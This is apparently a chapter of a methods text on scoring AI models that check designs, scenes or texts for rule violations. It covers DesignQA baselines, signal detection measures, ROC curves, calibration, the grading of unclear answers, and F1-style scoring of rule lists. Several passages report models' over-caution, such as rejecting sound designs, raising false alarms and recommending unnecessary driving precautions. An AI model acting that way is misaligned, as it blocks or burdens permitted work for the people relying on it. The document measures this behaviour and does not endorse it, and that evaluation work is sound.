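*DesignQA* is a good case to practice on because it is carefully made and its weaknesses appear only when you count the answers. Its 1,449 questions cover the rulebook of the Formula SAE student race-car competition and the designs of MIT's team. People from three groups wrote the questions: the racing team, the software company Autodesk and academia. Most of the questions written by hand were reviewed by the two groups that had not written them.

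The main compliance test covers 20 rules about dimensions. Each rule has three drawings: a compliant one with written dimensions, a violating one with written dimensions, and a compliant one with only a scale bar. The researchers made no violating drawings with scale bars because the team's real design follows the rules, and they could not create a violation just by changing a number. They asked about each drawing twice, once with an accompanying view that highlights the relevant parts, for a total of 120 questions.

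The correct answer is therefore "yes, it complies" for 80 questions and "no" for 40. The published baseline is a coin flip, at 50%, but the constant answers tell a different story (the models here saw only excerpts of the rulebook that a search program had picked out):

| | Written dimensions (80) | Scale bar (40) | All 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Always "no" | 50% | 0% | 33% |
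| GPT-4o | 66% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 54% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-4 with vision | 45% | 0% | 30% |

GPT-4o looks well above chance, but it got 81 questions right, one more than a model that always says "yes". Of the seven setups that the researchers tested, only one other did better than that constant answer: GPT-4o with the whole rulebook, at 82.5%. (The paper's breakdown for that setup, 79% and 75%, can't be right, because no average of those two numbers reaches 82.5%.)

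Since every scale-bar drawing complies, accuracy on those drawings equals specificity. GPT-4 scored zero on them, and its whole row of results is close to what always answering "no" would produce. This could be uniform rejection, but GPT-4 sometimes explained that it could not measure dimensions in images, and an answer that is neither "yes" nor "no" would presumably also count as wrong. Its score on these drawings rose to 28% when it was given the whole rulebook, so missing information probably explains part of the problem. A "cannot tell" option would have made the cause much clearer.

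A model could also get a third of the test right without measuring anything, by answering "yes" whenever a scale bar appears.

The wording improves on the printing test in one respect. For drawings with written dimensions, the prompt instructs the model to assume that any dimension not shown complies, which removes a valid reason for answering "no". But the model is only asked whether the design complies, never whether it violates the rule. The 120 questions, which cover 20 rules, are also not independent, since the 40 about faulty designs come from only 20 drawings.

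Models must also explain each answer, and the benchmark grades the explanation by its similarity to one written by a person. BLEU-2 counts shared words and pairs of words. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. A third measure compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. None of them measures whether the model found the right fault. If the reference is "The tube is 25 mm thick, so the design complies with the rule" and the model writes "The tube is 25 mm thick, so the design violates the rule," the ROUGE-L score is 0.88, although the conclusion is the opposite. Any model's best average on the dimension questions was 0.34. The researchers suspect that Google's Gemini 1.0 did well on the word-matching measures because its explanations were short.

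A smaller set has 16 compliance questions about functional performance, such as whether a part is strong enough. Some come in pairs with opposite answers, which is good practice, but with so few questions, each answer changes the score by about six percentage points.

The coin-flip baseline has carried over into later work. In *MCERF*, Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on the same dimension questions. It scored 30% without the rulebook, 63% with a simple search of it and 82% with the best of their own methods. Always answering "yes" would have beaten the 63%, which looks like moderate success only against a 50% baseline. The 82% is a real improvement, but they report only accuracy for the yes/no answers, not how the roughly 22 errors split between false alarms and misses. If all were false alarms, the model caught every violation and cleared 73% of the sound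 drawings. If all were misses, it cleared every sound drawing but caught only 45% of the violations.

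## Scoring yes/no verdicts

A useful score for yes/no verdicts must count false alarms and misses separately. It should also separate discrimination, a model's ability to tell yes cases from no cases, from leaning, the verdict it favors when the evidence is unclear.

In an invented example, three checkers examine the same 100 designs, 20 of which are faulty. Checker A rejects all 100. Checker B catches 19 of the faulty designs but rejects 24 sound ones. Checker C catches 15 and rejects 4 sound ones.

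| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty designs caught (of 20) | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Sound designs rejected (of 80) | 80 | 24 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 20% | 75% | 91% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 95% | 75% |
| Specificity | 0% | 70% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 82.5% | 85% |

### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

C is far more accurate than B, which does worse than a checker that passes every design and would score 80%. This ranking depends on the share of designs that are faulty. If 80 of the 100 had been faulty and both checkers had kept the same sensitivity and specificity, B would have scored 90% and C 79%.

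Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, does not change with the mix of faulty and sound designs. A checker that always gives the same answer scores 50%, and B and C get similar scores. Balanced accuracy is the best single number to quote, but it does not show which way a checker leans. A checker with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity would also score 82.5%, but it would miss six faulty designs where B misses one.

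The simplest measure of leaning is the rejection rate minus the true failure rate, the crude measure from the discussion of calibration. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) uses the same kind of difference to measure a bias towards "yes". A scores +80 percentage points, B +23 and C −1. C looks neutral only because its five misses and four false alarms nearly cancel out. On an even split of faulty and sound designs, C would score −10, so this measure works best on balanced sets.

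The same paper uses matched pairs and also reports *paired accuracy*, the share of pairs in which a model judges both members correctly. A model that rejects everything gets 50% of the individual answers right but has a paired accuracy of zero, whereas random guessing would average a paired accuracy of 25%.

### Ability and leaning as two numbers

Signal detection theory, which earlier described the doctor looking for cancer, gives one number for ability and another for leaning. Let $H$ be the hit rate (another name for sensitivity) and $F$ the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity). Then

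$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It gives 0 for a rate of 50%, 1.645 for 95% and −1.645 for 5%, and any spreadsheet can calculate it.

The formulas can be derived by assuming that the evidence of a fault in sound designs follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the evidence in faulty designs follows the same curve shifted up by $d'$. A checker rejects a design when the evidence exceeds a threshold $t$, so $z(F) = -t$ and $z(H) = d' - t$. Subtracting $z(F)$ from $z(H)$ cancels the threshold and leaves $d'$, the distance between the curves. The formula for $c$ gives $t - d'/2$, the threshold's height above the midpoint between the two curves.

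For B, $d'$ is 1.645 + 0.524 = 2.17 and $c$ is −0.56. For C, $d'$ is 0.674 + 1.645 = 2.32 and $c$ is +0.49. The two are about equally good at telling faulty designs from sound ones, but B leans toward rejecting designs and C toward accepting them. If B raised its threshold until it rejected only four sound designs, the theory predicts that it would catch about 14 faulty ones, one fewer than C.

A negative $c$ means a bias toward reporting violations. Signal detection researchers call this a "liberal" threshold and the opposite "conservative", so an over-cautious safety checker is liberal in their terms. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) warn in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that some authors omit the minus sign from the formula for $c$, so it's worth checking the sign convention before comparing published values.

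Two real models have shown the same pattern as B and C, but with much less ability. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) tested whether models report a moment of contact that is missing from some videos. Qwen2.5-72B had a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 63%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 83% and 33%. Both had a $d'$ of 0.51, but $c$ was +0.08 for Qwen and −0.70 for Gemini. Their accuracy figures, 60% and 58%, do not show this difference.

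Human results give some sense of scale. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, gave difficult pairs of fingerprints to 44 examiners and 44 novices. The examiners recognized 77% of the matching pairs and the novices 70%. The groups differed more on the pairs that did not match, where the examiners wrongly declared a match for 12% and the novices for 52%. Those pooled rates give a $d'$ of 1.92 for the examiners and 0.48 for the novices.

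### When a rate is 0 or 1

The formulas don't work for A, because $z(1)$ is infinite. A common remedy, the *log-linear correction*, adds 0.5 each to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the numbers of faulty and sound items. A's hit rate becomes 20.5/21 and its false-alarm rate 80.5/81, which gives a $d'$ of −0.52 and a $c$ of −2.24.

The strongly negative $c$ makes sense, but the negative $d'$ is an artifact of the correction. Although A rejects every design, the correction lowers the rejection rate more in the smaller group, so A appears to reject sound designs more readily than faulty ones. With 50 designs of each kind, $d'$ would be exactly 0, and according to Stanislaw and Todorov most researchers assume 0 whenever both rates are 1. Even that value would not be evidence that A cannot tell the designs apart, so "not estimable" is the more accurate entry.

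A negative $d'$ can also reflect performance that is truly worse than chance. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models whether two photographs showed the same individual animal. The hardest pairs showed either different animals that looked alike or the same animal looking different. On those pairs, 17 models did worse than chance, as one would expect if they judged by general appearance.

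Another common correction changes only the extreme rates, replacing 1 with $1 - 1/(2N)$ and 0 with $1/(2N)$, where $N$ is the number of items used to compute the rate. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values* (Hautus, 1995) compared this correction with the log-linear rule in simulations. The log-linear rule was usually less biased and always erred on the low side, while the other could err either way.

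The errors were especially large for observers who said "yes" to nearly everything. Hautus simulated one with a true $d'$ of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95%. The $1/(2N)$ rule gave an average estimate of 0.56 with 100 trials and 0.95 with 400. A heavily over-cautious model also says "yes" to nearly everything, so a low $d'$ from a small test may come partly from the correction.

Advocates of the log-linear rule apply it to all results, extreme or not. Doing so here would lower B's $d'$ to 1.98 and C's to 2.23. With only 20 faulty designs in the set, a single verdict can change $d'$ even more. If B had missed one more faulty design, its uncorrected $d'$ would have dropped from 2.17 to 1.81. The small gap between B and C therefore means very little.

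A different problem arises when a model catches almost every fault but clears only some sound items. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell word pairs they had completed themselves from pairs they had been given. The hit rate was at its ceiling, which fixed $z(H)$ at about 2.75. Substituting that value into the two formulas gives $d' = 5.5 + 2c$, so $c$ adds no information to $d'$, and a lower false-alarm rate could come from either better discrimination or a higher threshold. Testers can avoid this by including subtler faults, so that the model misses some.

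### Comparing leaning across tests

The zero point of $c$ is the midpoint between the sound and faulty items in a particular test. If a tester replaces the sound designs with near misses and B's false-alarm rate rises from 30% to 50%, B's $c$ falls from −0.56 to −0.82, although B's threshold has not moved. Dong and colleagues object to comparing $c$ across benchmarks for this reason.

One solution was to calculate the strength of the evidence in each question by a fixed rule, then find the strength at which a model says "yes" half the time. On a scale from −3 to 3, this point was +2.18 for one release of a Mistral model and −1.10 for another release of the same size, on opposite sides of the correct boundary.

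For a rule requiring walls at least 0.8 mm thick, a tester could vary only the thickness and find where the model switches from rejecting to accepting. If it switches at 1.2 mm, it is over-cautious by 0.4 mm, a figure that means the same in any test. This method requires the model to switch. For 9 of the 21 models whose thresholds Dong and colleagues could determine well, the share of "yes" answers never reached half, so the point where it would do so came from the fitted curve rather than the data. A model that rejects walls of every thickness would raise the same problem.

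### Scores and the ROC curve

If a model gives a score with each verdict, the tester can choose the threshold afterwards. Suppose that A also gives each design a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and rejects any design that scores above 50. Every design does, so A rejects them all, but its scores still separate most of the faulty designs from most of the sound ones. Of the 20 faulty designs, 18 score above 85, compared with only 16 of the 80 sound ones. Raising the threshold to 85 would give a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 80% and a $d'$ of 2.12, about the same as B's.

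The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. It runs from the corner where the checker passes everything to the corner where it rejects everything. Every checker's curve includes both corners, so A's verdicts can't be used to judge its ability. B's verdicts give a point at 30% false alarms and 95% hits, and C's give one at 5% and 75%.

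The area under the curve is the chance that a random faulty design gets a higher score than a random sound one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Yes/no answers give only one point on the curve, and many curves pass through that point, so they don't determine the area without further assumptions. If the scores for both kinds of design follow bell curves with equal spread, the area is 0.94 for B and 0.95 for C. Joining each point to the curve's two endpoints with straight lines instead gives 0.825 and 0.85, which are the balanced accuracies. An "area under the curve" calculated from yes/no answers may therefore just be the balanced accuracy.

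The assumption of equal spread also underlies $d'$. A yes/no test cannot check it, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider it particularly doubtful. It could easily fail for designs, since some faults are glaring and others barely visible. $d'$ would then change with the threshold even if the model's ability stayed the same. Graded scores make the assumption testable.

A tester can get such scores by asking for a rating, as Robson and colleagues did with a 12-point scale from "sure different" to "sure same". A scale with 12 levels gives 11 points on the curve. Cacioli instead used the probabilities that language models assigned to their answers, which requires access to those probabilities.

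With matched pairs, the tester can do without a score by showing the model both drawings and asking which one breaks the rule. The model can't reject both, so its threshold doesn't affect the result. Under the theory's assumptions, the share of correct choices equals the area under the ROC curve. The faulty drawing should come first in half the pairs, in case the model tends to pick the first image.

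### Measuring calibration

Multiplying all of a model's probabilities by a half leaves the ROC curve unchanged, because the designs stay in the same order. Checking whether the probabilities themselves are right requires other measures. The most common is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability of failure $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a faulty design and 0 for a sound one:

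$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. If 20 of the 100 designs are faulty, a checker that gives every design a 20% chance of being faulty scores 0.16, and one that gives every design a 90% chance scores 0.65. Neither checker distinguishes faulty designs from sound ones, so the difference of 0.49 comes entirely from the second checker's pessimism. It equals the square of the gap between 90% and the true rate of 20%. In general, the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so a poor score alone does not show which of them is poor.

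A *reliability diagram* shows calibration more directly. The tester groups designs with similar stated probabilities of failure and plots each group's share of faulty designs against its average stated probability. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is over-pessimistic. If 40 designs received probabilities of around 50% and only 10 were faulty, the point would be at 25% instead of 50%. With 100 designs, three or four groups are better than ten, because a percentage based on only ten designs is very noisy.

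Both measures need probabilities rather than plain verdicts. Entering verdicts into the Brier score as 0 and 1 gives the error rate: 0.80 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.09 for C. The probabilities behind a model's words also need checking before anyone relies on them. *Represented but misread* found that after post-training (the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant), the log-odds implied by language models' answers varied far more between texts of the same class.

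The test set also needs a realistic share of faulty items. A model calibrated for work in which 5% of designs are faulty will seem too optimistic on a set where half are faulty. An even split suits a test of discrimination, but testers who use one to measure calibration need to reweight the results.

### The Risk Bias Score

Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *LogiScope-VQA*, propose a single number for leaning in safety judgments. They tested models on warehouse hazards and found that most leaned towards over-reporting. With FNR for the miss rate and FPR for the false-alarm rate, their *Risk Bias Score* is

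$$\text{RBS} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\log\frac{\text{FNR}+\epsilon}{\text{FPR}+\epsilon}}{c}\right), \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-8},\; c = 2.$$

(This $c$ is a fixed constant, unrelated to the threshold measure above.) Negative scores mean over-reporting, which Zhou and colleagues call "conservative", the opposite of the signal detection usage. If the logarithm is the natural one, the formula simplifies. Ignoring the tiny $\epsilon$, it equals

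$$\frac{\text{FNR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{FNR} + \text{FPR}}.$$

The score therefore depends only on the ratio of the two error rates and ignores their size:

| Checker | Misses | False alarms | Risk Bias Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | −1.00 |
| B | 5% | 30% | −0.71 |
| C | 25% | 5% | +0.67 |
| Poor but even | 40% | 40% | 0.00 |
| Nearly perfect | 0.1% | 1% | −0.82 |

A model that wrongly rejects 40% of sound designs and wrongly accepts 40% of flawed ones gets the ideal score of 0. A model that makes hardly any mistakes can get a more biased score than B, which rejects nearly a third of sound designs. A checker that makes no mistakes on the 100 designs also scores 0, but a single false alarm would move its score to almost exactly −1, the same as A's.

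The number is still a reasonable measure of which kind of error is more frequent and by what factor, but it isn't enough on its own. Zhou and colleagues also plot the share of hazards caught against the false-alarm rate for 100 hazardous scenes and matching safe ones, and that plot is more informative.

### Answers that commit to nothing

All these measures assume that every answer is a clear "yes" or "no". Real answers may hedge, go off topic or end early, so the grading program needs a rule for handling them. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) examined the official grading code of eight benchmarks for image-reading models and ran it on the answers of five open models.

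In one of the benchmarks, MMAD, models judge whether an industrial part is defective. One model answered, "The object is a nail." The official grader could not find a choice in that answer, so it picked the option with the most similar spelling, which was "Yes", and marked the answer correct. If the nail had not been defective, the same rule would have recorded a false alarm, even though the model had not reported a defect.

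The choice of scoring rule had a large effect on two of the five models, Pixtral-12B and Llama-3.2-11B, which failed to give a clear option letter on 29% and 37% of the 1,670 questions. Under the closest-spelling rule, they scored 66% and 74%. Marking unclear answers as wrong lowered their scores on the same answers to 44% and 52%. The other three models always gave a clear letter, so they scored the same under both rules.

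Marking unclear answers as wrong also biases the scores. People who read 110 of the unclear MMAD answers without seeing the correct ones found a definite choice in only 23% of them, but the spelling rule had marked 72% correct. In 17%, the model had given the right answer in words, such as "No.", and the stricter rule marked it wrong because it wasn't a letter.

Ignoring the text and taking the option the model gives the highest probability can be worse. On a medical benchmark, this method chose option A for Llama in 459 of 600 questions, although A was correct in only 29%. Llama scored 40% with this method and 57% with the spelling rule.

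Even a model that always follows the format can be scored wrongly. One reasoning model repeated the answer options in its working before giving its verdict. Graders that took the last letter in the response scored it at 78%, and those that took the first scored it at 69%. Hasan and Lwowski found no robust change in the ranking of models when they varied only the rule for unclear answers. The problem therefore mostly affects the scores themselves, which are used to estimate over-caution.

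The audit measured accuracy, so it doesn't show how many false alarms such rules create. To illustrate with the invented example, suppose C now answers that it needs more information on 16 of the 76 sound designs it had cleared. If the grader counts those answers as passes, C's specificity stays at 95%. If the grader drops them, it falls to 94%. If the grader counts them as rejections, it falls to 75%, $d'$ drops from 2.32 to 1.35, and $c$ goes from +0.49 to 0. Marking them as wrong has the same effect, since the wrong verdict on a sound design is a rejection.

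Robson and colleagues also recommend counting "cannot tell" answers separately. Testers who do this can still ask the model for its best guess afterwards. Hasan and Lwowski advise publishing the share of unusable answers and the score under at least two grading rules. They estimate that having people read the unclear answers takes about one working day per benchmark and is clearly worth doing when there are many of them.

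### A minimal report

*Visual Sanad* (2026), which tests whether models accept false citations of the Qur'an shown in images, has a results table worth copying. For each model and prompt, it lists the number of items, unreadable answers, both error rates and how often the model answered "valid". The table shows that GPT-4o, which was 88% accurate under the ordinary prompt, accepted 15% of the invalid citations but rejected fewer than 2% of the valid ones.

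A similar table for the three checkers appears below. The exact prompt and the rule for unclear answers should accompany it. The table omits precision because precision depends on the base rate in use. The intervals matter as much as the percentages. B's and C's intervals overlap for sensitivity, because each sensitivity estimate is based on only 20 designs, but they do not overlap for specificity.

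| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty / sound designs | 20 / 80 | 20 / 80 | 20 / 80 |
| No usable answer (faulty / sound) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 100% (84–100%) | 95% (76–99%) | 75% (53–89%) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 0% (0–5%) | 70% (59–79%) | 95% (88–98%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 82.5% | 85% |
| Share rejected (20% are faulty) | 100% | 43% | 19% |
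| Ability, $d'$ | not estimable | 2.17 | 2.32 |
| Leaning, $c$ | −2.24 (corrected) | −0.56 | +0.49 |

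## Scoring lists of violated rules

A list of violated rules gives a separate yes/no verdict on every rule in the rulebook. Checking only whether the list includes the right rule is the same mistake as measuring only sensitivity, because a model that lists every rule every time always includes the right one.

### Measures for a single list

Suppose that a part breaks rules 2 and 5, and a model names rules 2, 3 and 7. With $V$ for the set of rules violated and $M$ for the set the model names, the main measures are

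$$\text{precision} = \frac{|M \cap V|}{|M|}, \quad \text{recall} = \frac{|M \cap V|}{|V|}, \quad F_1 = \frac{2\,|M \cap V|}{|M| + |V|}, \quad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{|M \cap V|}{|M \cup V|}.$$

One of the three named rules is right, so precision is 1/3. The model found one of the two violations, so recall is 1/2, and F1 is 2/5. *Jaccard overlap* divides the number of rules on both lists (one) by the number on at least one list (four), giving 1/4. *Exact match* gives credit only if the two lists are identical, and *any overlap* gives credit if they share at least one rule. The ratio of rules named to rules violated is 3/2.

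The next table shows how these measures score four answers about a part that breaks one of ten rules. The last row uses the printing test's scoring without the point for the verdict.

| | Right rule only | Right rule and one wrong | All ten rules | One wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0 |
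| Jaccard | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules named per rule violated | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Printing-test points | 1 | 0 | −8 | −1 |

Scoring by any overlap or by recall rewards long lists. Exact match penalizes one extra rule as much as nine. F1 and Jaccard are better compromises, but they don't show whether a list is too long or too short. Naming two rules when only one of them is broken gives the same F1 and Jaccard scores as naming only one of two broken rules.

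The ratio shows whether a model lists too many or too few rules, but not whether they are the right ones, so a model can get a perfect 1 by always naming one wrong rule. It is most useful alongside precision, since recall equals precision times the ratio.

### Combining many lists

Pooled or "micro" F1 scores a whole test by adding up the right, wrong and missing rules over all items and calculating a single F1 from the totals. "Macro" F1 is the average of the F1 scores calculated separately for each rule.

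Macro F1 can stay high even when a model lists one rule far too often. For example, a model might check 100 faulty parts, each breaking one of ten rules, with ten parts per rule. If it always names the right rule but also reports an overhang every time, nine rules get an F1 of 1 and the overhang rule gets 0.18, so the macro F1 is 0.92. The pooled F1 is only 0.69, because 90 of the 190 rules named are wrong.

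Pooled F1 has the opposite weakness, because a model can score well by handling the common rules and neglecting the rare ones. In *GMP*, a test of text moderation, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a pooled F1 of 0.79 but a macro F1 of 0.54 (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the Dong and colleagues who studied tool use). The test had 575 texts that contained insults and only 34 that concerned drug abuse.

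### Empty lists on sound items

If a part breaks no rules, the correct answer is an empty list, and recall is 0/0. If the model also returns an empty list, precision, F1 and Jaccard are 0/0 too. The tester has to choose a value for these undefined scores. It makes sense to score an empty list as 1 and any other list as 0, but some scoring software returns 0 for an undefined ratio, which would penalize a model for a correct answer.

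Pooled counts only partly avoid the problem. They correctly lower precision when the model names rules on sound items, but a correct empty list adds nothing to the score. The best solution is to report separately how often the model names no rules when the item is sound.

The GMP benchmark defines a measure of this kind, "safety accuracy", as the share of harmless texts for which the model lists no violation, but the published scores don't fit that definition. The test has 420 harmless texts, and no whole number of them gives Claude Sonnet 4's score of 95.43%. That score matches 1,336 of all 1,400 texts, and the scores of the other five models in the table also fit a total of 1,400. The measure therefore seems to be the share of all texts that the model correctly judged harmful or harmless. If all 64 of Claude's errors were false alarms, it flagged 15% of the harmless texts, about three times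 the 4.57% implied by the stated definition.

### GPT-4V's lists in the printing test

For the 30 queries about faulty parts, Picard and colleagues report 14 correctly listed rules and 65 wrongly listed ones in their table. They give 13 correct in their text, so both versions appear below. The random lists in the last column are drawn from the ten rules and have the same average length as GPT-4V's lists.

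| | GPT-4V (14 right) | GPT-4V (13 right) | Naming all ten rules | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 18% | 17% | 10% | 10% |
| Recall | 47% | 43% | 100% | 26% |
| Pooled F1 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Rules named per answer | 2.6 | 2.6 | 10 | 2.6 |

GPT-4V's mean Jaccard overlap was 0.19, and none of its lists matched exactly. Macro F1 can't be calculated because the table shows only how many wrong rules GPT-4V listed, not which ones.

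A random list of $k$ rules out of $n$ includes the one right rule with probability $k/n$, which is 26% for 2.6 rules out of ten. If the list could include any of the 11 headings numbered in the prompt, one of which was never right, the probability would be 24%. GPT-4V's recall of 43% or 47% is well above either figure, so its lists seem to have contained some information about the parts.

This result also helps test the suspicion that GPT-4V simply named overhangs and bridges for most parts. Exactly one faulty part breaks each rule, so a model that always named those two would be right for two parts out of ten, no better than naming two rules at random. More generally, no method that ignores the drawing when choosing lists can beat the baseline on average.

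Still, ten parts is a small sample. In the first trial, GPT-4V named the right rule for five of them, with lists averaging 2.4 rules. Random lists of the same lengths would do at least that well about 6% of the time. The second and third trials add little evidence because they mostly repeat the first.

All these figures also leave out the sound parts, where any rule a model names is wrong. If GPT-4V named as many rules for sound parts as for faulty ones, its overall precision was about 9%.

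### How much a wrong rule should cost

The printing test's scoring, with one point for the right rule and one point off for each wrong one, determines when it is worth naming a rule. If the penalty is $\lambda$ points and the model thinks a rule is broken with probability $p$, naming it changes the expected score by $p - \lambda(1-p)$, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

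With a penalty of one point, a model should list a rule only when it gives that rule a more than 50% chance of being broken. Since each faulty part breaks one rule, the best list would never have more than one entry, and it should be empty when no rule passes 50%. This penalty suits a checker whose findings go straight into a redesign, but it is too strict if an engineer will check each suggestion in a few seconds and wants to see the three most likely faults.

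With a penalty of 1/9, random guessing among ten rules scores zero on average, as does naming all ten. GPT-4V's lists then score 14 − 65/9, or about 6.8 points out of 30. With a one-point penalty they score −51, and they break even at a penalty of about 0.22. Whether the lists were better than no lists therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong rule. Reporting right and wrong rules separately, as Picard and colleagues did for the faulty parts, lets readers choose their own penalty.

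A model can only account for the penalty if the prompt describes it. The tester should therefore tell the model how to treat uncertain rules, for example by asking it to list only those it rates as more likely broken than not.

### Loose and exact agreement

Two recent tests report both any overlap and exact match, and the two scores can differ enormously. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) showed three open models 500 road scenes from Bangladesh and asked which defensive actions a driver should take. The models could choose from eight actions, such as slowing down or avoiding overtaking, or answer "no action".

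*EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify the advertising rules that Chinese online product listings broke. It used 13,961 images and 2,833 texts to test 26 models, 12 of which could read images. In one track, the model received a short rulebook for the type of product, with about five options on average. In the other, it received one long rulebook with 26 options, with overlapping rules merged.

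| | Any overlap | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| **Driving actions** | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.6% | 1.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 70.6% | 0.4% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 73.2% | 1.0% |
| **Product images, separate rulebooks** | | |
| GPT-4o | 58.5% | 27.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.8% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 22.1% |
| **Product images, merged rulebook** | | |
| GPT-4o | 64.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.6% | 56.8% |
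| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6% | 54.5% |

The overlap column makes the driving scores look better than they are, because lists drawn from only eight actions often overlap by chance. If the correct list and the model's list each had three actions, a random list would overlap the correct one 82% of the time, match it exactly 1.8% of the time and have a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.26. With two actions each, the figures would be 46%, 3.6% and 0.18. The models' mean Jaccard scores were 0.22, 0.26 and 0.30, which are hard to distinguish from guessing without knowing the lengths of the lists.

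The models made both kinds of error, adding unnecessary actions to some lists and omitting necessary ones from others. Al Maruf and colleagues report that the models often recommended general precautions, such as slowing down and preparing to brake, but had trouble choosing specific ones, such as keeping a distance or watching for something hidden behind a bus.

The 55 scenes without a major hazard give clearer evidence of over-caution. The prompt required "no action" for each of them, but Qwen's list exactly matched the correct one in only eight scenes in the whole test. If the correct lists follow the prompt, Qwen must have recommended some unnecessary action in at least 47 of the 55. A program that always answered "no action" would have matched exactly in 11% of all scenes, far more often than any of the models. MiniCPM also described the risk as at least partly immediate in all 500 scenes.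 But not every error was over-cautious, since InternVL3 didn't recognize any of the 58 high-severity scenes as high severity.

In the product test, the gap between loose and exact agreement was 17 to 35 percentage points for image-reading models with separate rulebooks. The gap includes every partly right answer, whether the model named too many rules or too few, and Xu and colleagues don't separate the two. Their examples of errors are mostly missed violations, such as cases where the model overlooked a prohibited claim among harmless words or misread text in the image.

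Gemini 2.5 Pro may be an exception. With the merged rulebook, it had the highest any-overlap score of the three models in the table but the lowest exact match, which is what longer lists would produce. The any-overlap score is especially easy to exploit in this test because "no violation" is one of the options, so a model that selected every option would score 100%. Xu and colleagues note that some weaker models did combine "no violation" with violations, although the rules forbid it.

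### Extra rules or missing ones

Most other tests of rule lists report only F1, which leaves readers to work out whether the errors are extra rules or missing ones. Sinnona and colleagues gave models a chart's specification, with or without a picture of the chart, and asked which of 57 design rules it broke, using a solver's labels as the answer key. These are the macro F1 scores on their 2,000 generated charts:

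| | Specification only | With picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.58 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | not tested |
| LLaVA 13B | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 0.17 | not tested |

Of the 114,000 possible pairs of chart and rule, 12,858 (11%) are violations. Listing every rule for every chart would therefore have a precision of 11% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of about 0.20 if the rules were equally common and somewhat less if they weren't. The three weakest models do about as well as this strategy, which ignores the chart entirely. The picture helped the two strongest models that could use it only slightly.

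An F1 of 0.68 could come from many extra rules, many missing ones or a mixture. Very low scores are more informative. In their companion study of text-only checking, Sinnona and colleagues give the F1 for each rule, and GPT-OSS 20B ranges from 1.00 for spotting a logarithmic scale to 0.00 for two rules about having too many values on a scale or axis. F1 is zero only if the model never correctly names the rule, so it missed practically every violation of those two. (For one of the two, the models' data excerpts were too short to show a violation.)

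The models were much better at repairing a violation when told which rule to fix. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed the specified violation from 94% of the charts. This suggests that it understood most of the rules and that part of the difficulty was checking 57 of them at once.

If a study gives both F1 and recall, readers can recover the ratio of rules named to rules violated:

$$\frac{\text{rules named}}{\text{rules violated}} = \frac{2 \times \text{recall}}{F_1} - 1.$$

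This is useful for the GMP benchmark, where Dong and colleagues conclude that models tend to overlook violations that occur together. They report pooled F1 and "coverage", which is recall averaged over harmful texts and should be close to pooled recall. Kimi K2 had an F1 of 0.72 and a coverage of 0.64, which imply a ratio of predicted to true labels of about 0.8, so it named too few violations. Qwen3-30B had an F1 of 0.70 and a coverage of 0.80, which imply a ratio of about 1.3, so extra labels were the larger problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 was near balance, at 1.1.

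Some rules are exceptions, so an extra rule in a model's list is not always a false alarm. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) broke the content policies of large social media platforms into 93 small rules, then asked models which rules were activated by each of 2,166 combinations of image and text. Some of the rules describe prohibited content, while others describe purposes that can excuse it, such as raising awareness of violence. A model is too lenient if it wrongly activates an excuse, and may be too strict if it misses one.

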